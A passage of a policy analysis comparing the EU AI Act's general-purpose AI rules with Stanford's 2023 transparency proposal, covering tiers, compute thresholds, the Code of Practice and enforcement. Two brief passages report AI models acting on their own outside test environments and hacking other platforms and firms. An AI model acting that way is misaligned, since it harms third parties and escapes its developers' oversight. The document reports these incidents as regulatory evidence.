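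Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute if it is trained on a huge amount of data. But the general point about efficiency is hard to dispute, and Heim and Koessler accept it. They expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker objects mainly to using a fixed compute threshold as the only test, and would replace it with an index of several measures whose cut-off changes as models change. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and suggest adding user numbers to catch the most widely used models. They still disagree with Hooker about models like the first one in the example, which a compute filter would miss. Heim and Koessler would leave many of the risks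 from such models to other laws.

By 2025, Bommasani, Ho and Liang had moved towards this middle position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of a rule. For example, a rule about misuse could use tests of dangerous capabilities, while a rule about large-scale disruption could use impact. The report advises against using compute alone and says compute may work best as an initial filter, if governments use it at all. It still calls impact promising, but acknowledges that developers may not know their models' impact, especially when the models are open.

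The California report also identifies a timing problem that applies to the 2023 proposal. A developer can't reasonably follow rules about training data if it learns only after releasing a model that they apply. The Stanford proposal assigned developers to its high-impact tier based on demonstrated impact, and the tier included duties on training data and energy-efficient design. For the small team in the example, those duties would come too late for the model that triggered them, so the duties could only affect its next one.

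## How much of the proposal is in the final law, and did Stanford put it there?

The final AI Act requires providers to disclose most of the information that the Stanford researchers wanted published, but nearly all of it goes to regulators and downstream firms instead of the public. Like the proposal, the Act has two tiers, but it sorts models mainly by training compute. Stanford probably had little effect on any of this. Almost everything the two texts share was in an EU draft before the proposal came out on 1 December 2023, and the proposal's most original parts are not in the Act. The researchers had a more direct role later, when two of them helped write the EU's guidance for companies.

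### The same facts for a smaller audience

On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with Parliament's June 2023 position and Stanford's proposal. They counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, classified each as disclosure or substantive, and recorded which providers it covers and who receives the information. Most of the 25 require disclosure to governments or downstream firms, and only one requires disclosure to the public.

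The law's text supports this. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for providers of GPAI models:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

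The summary of training content is the only public disclosure. As in the Stanford proposal, it covers all the content, not just copyrighted material. But the Act deals with copyright in a separate policy, which has no equivalent in the Stanford proposal.

The documentation for authorities must include the model's size, the origin of its data, its training compute in FLOPs and its energy use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page. The shorter list for downstream firms, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, leaves out compute and energy. Journalists and academics have no right to see either set of documents. A company could therefore obey the Act and still score zero on compute and energy under Stanford's June 2023 rubric.

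Bommasani and colleagues thought this made it much less obvious how disclosure would lead to accountability, since few people would see the information. That seems right for training data, which outsiders such as authors and researchers have their own reasons to examine. Public access matters less for training compute, which the AI Office needs to know to apply the Act's threshold. Confidentiality may even help if companies give a regulator more exact compute figures than they would publish.

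The Stanford researchers also wanted to exempt groups with very few resources, whereas the Act exempts open models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic information about it, doesn't have to write either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. So a large company can avoid the paperwork by releasing a smaller model openly, though the Stanford proposal would have covered that model.

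### What the upper tier requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four more duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

The testing and security duties closely match Stanford's high-impact tier. The duty to mitigate goes further than Stanford's proposal. A provider that found its model giving dangerous medical advice would have to reduce the danger as well as report it, at least if the danger was large enough to count as systemic. But Article 55 has no counterpart to Stanford's duties to save energy and to build in safeguards against unlawful content.

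Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the Act also lacks their proposals for third-party auditor access and for reports of harm from people outside the company. They are right about what providers must do, but they omit some of what the Act contains.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes a power close to auditing. The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when a provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, including source code, and fine providers that refuse. The experts can come from the scientific panel, a body of 60 specialists the Commission has recruited to advise the AI Office. Stanford would have made access for approved auditors a standing duty, whereas under the Act outside experts examine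 a model only when the regulator decides to investigate.

The Act requires providers to report incidents. The Stanford researchers also wanted a central platform that users and other outsiders could use. A July 2026 case suggests why this might matter. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face's platform. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

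The same report describes three channels the Commission has since opened. Anyone can complain about suspected breaches that fall under the AI Office's sole authority, downstream providers can complain about the companies whose models they use, and people who work with AI providers can report wrongdoing confidentially. These are the nearest thing in the EU system to the platform Stanford wanted. However, they take allegations that someone broke the law, whereas Stanford's platform would have taken reports of harm even if no one had broken the law.

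### Compute first, users second

A GPAI model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes a model has these once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At the chip speed in Heim and Koessler's example, 10,000 Nvidia A100s would pass that threshold in a little over five weeks. When Bommasani and colleagues made their comparison, estimates from the research group Epoch put eight models from seven developers above the threshold, including Mistral Large, whose developer had lobbied against the tier.

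The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists seven criteria it must consider, including the model's size, data, compute and test results. Two others are the number of registered end-users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

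The Stanford researchers proposed impact as the main test, with other measures as a fallback. The Act reverses that order. Its compute test applies by default, and the Commission considers use when it decides to look at a particular model.

The reversal matters for a model that takes little compute to train but that thousands of firms build into recruitment software. Such a model would fall below the compute threshold and enter the upper tier only if the Commission designated it, and it is unclear whether the Commission could. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, and Kutterer asked whether this would exclude the known risks of smaller models even when those risks become systemic. The criteria on reach suggest that lawmakers wanted to cover widely used models, but the definition makes that harder to argue.

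The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology improves. As of 27 July 2026 it was still 10²⁵.

### Where the shared features came from

Any feature that the negotiators took from the published proposal should first appear in EU texts after 1 December 2023. The two tiers came earlier, since Open Future had reported the Commission's plan for them on 3 October. The proposal, Stanford CRFM (2023), also describes its tiers as "in line with Spain".

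The other shared features are also older than the proposal:

- **The label "high-impact":** a Spanish proposal from early November already used it for the most heavily regulated foundation models, according to Akin Gump. It also gave the Commission access to models and provided for testing by internal or external red teams.
- **The training data summary:** Spain's draft of 28 November already covered training content in general. This is the closest match between the Stanford proposal and the Act, and the draft came three days earlier.
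- **User numbers:** Google argued in October against using them to define a tier, so negotiators must already have been considering them.
- **Incident reports and cybersecurity:** both were in Spain's draft of 28 November.

The most telling change came within a week of the proposal, when the text moved away from the Stanford researchers' request that negotiators put impact first. Under Spain's November draft, a model could enter the upper tier on its number of business users alone. In the leaked compromise of 7 December that Kutterer analysed, user numbers were only a factor for the Commission to consider, and the compute threshold had fallen from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. The features that Stanford did not take from an EU text were no more successful. For example, the Act doesn't include outside reporting of harms, which the researchers credited to academic work.

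A proposal's resemblance to the Act is weak evidence that it influenced the Act. In its October paper, Google asked lawmakers to define the most advanced models by benchmarks and to have the Commission set up a code of practice with industry and experts. The Act refers to benchmarks in its definition of the upper tier and relies on codes of practice, so judging by resemblance, one could credit Google as easily as Stanford. However, the Act also includes a compute threshold, which Google opposed.

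Kutterer wrote in January 2024 that the Commission and the Spanish presidency guided the agreement, which also drew on the positions of Parliament and the Council. The two-tier structure follows the Digital Services Act. A provider's right to contest its model's place in the upper tier resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant technology companies. The Stanford researchers had also cited the Digital Services Act, which may explain some of the similarity between their proposal and the final law.

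Academic work other than the Stanford proposals apparently influenced the compute threshold. Kutterer traces the idea of regulating by compute to a research centre on AI governance, and notes that a prominent July 2023 paper on frontier models had suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The timing doesn't rule out private influence. Bommasani and colleagues say that they "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the months after June 2023, so their ideas could have reached negotiators before publication. But they don't say whom they met or which clause changed as a result. The one known public exchange is Dragoş Tudorache's promise at the July 2023 panel to take up researchers' access to models. The final Act gives independent researchers no right to that access, though Tudorache may have raised the idea without success. An account from a negotiator, or a draft with Stanford's changes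 marked, would be much better evidence than the researchers' own comparison.

Stanford's influence is easier to see in the law's vocabulary. Parliament had borrowed most of its definition of a foundation model from a paper CRFM published in 2021, two years before the disclosure proposal. The final Act dropped the term, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that its definition of a GPAI model is still close to CRFM's.

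### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details to the voluntary Code of Practice, and a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance in another way. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the working group responsible for its Transparency chapter. Marietje Schaake, who co-wrote the Stanford proposal with him, chaired a different group.

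The chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* that providers can fill in for each model. It covers much of the same information as Stanford's Transparency Report, but specifies who receives each item.

| Stanford item | AI Office | Downstream firms | Required public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data sources | Types of source and how the provider obtained the data | Types of source | In the training summary |
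| Data summary | Size and main characteristics | How the provider cleaned the data | Training summary |
| Compute | FLOPs, hardware and time | No | No |
| Environment | Energy used in training | No | No |
| Model | Exact size, inputs and outputs | Size range, inputs and outputs | No |
| Model properties | No separate field | More information on request | No |
| Risks and mitigations | No field | No field | No |
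| Evaluations | No field | No field | No |
| Distribution channels | Yes | Channels open to them | No |
| Member states | No field | No field | No |
| Legal documents | Licence and use policy | Type of licence and use policy | No |
| Uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users | No separate field | No separate field | No |

Downstream firms should receive the information meant for them without asking. The AI Office has to request its information, state a legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities often get rougher figures, such as training compute to the nearest power of ten. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing any of the information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page.

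The form has no field for evaluations, which is odd because Article 53 requires a provider's technical documentation to include evaluation results. The form follows the first part of Annex XI, which doesn't mention results. Annex XI requires them only for models with systemic risk, which the Code covers in its Safety and Security chapter. The provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete the form without reporting any evaluation results.

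It's hard to tell how much of the form came from Bommasani, because the Act's annexes had already fixed most of the contents and a vice-chair is one of many people involved in such a document. The annex lists training time and computational resources, with FLOPs as an example. The form adds "hardware days", with Nvidia A100s as an example. This resembles the Stanford proposal, which included the amount of hardware and used the same chip as its example, but the A100 was an obvious choice for anyone writing about training. The Stanford researchers cared most about who should see the information, and on that the Code added encouragement but no requirement.

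The Safety and Security chapter brings back outside testing, but only for companies that sign it. They commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for evaluators and finds none. This commitment is closer to Stanford's external audits than anything in Article 55.

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which both opposed the two-tier plan in 2023, are also on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

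### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with 2% or €10 million in Parliament's draft.

The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is less clear how thoroughly the office can check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

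By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases, partly because its definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research and development before release. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that come from a model's development, so the exclusion may not be decisive.

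The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the package appears not to have changed the main GPAI rules. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels the passages that the package changed, and Articles 51, 53 and 92 have no labels. The package did delay the rules for high-risk uses. For example, a firm that builds recruitment software on a new model will not have high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, but the model's provider can already face a fine for withholding information from that firm.
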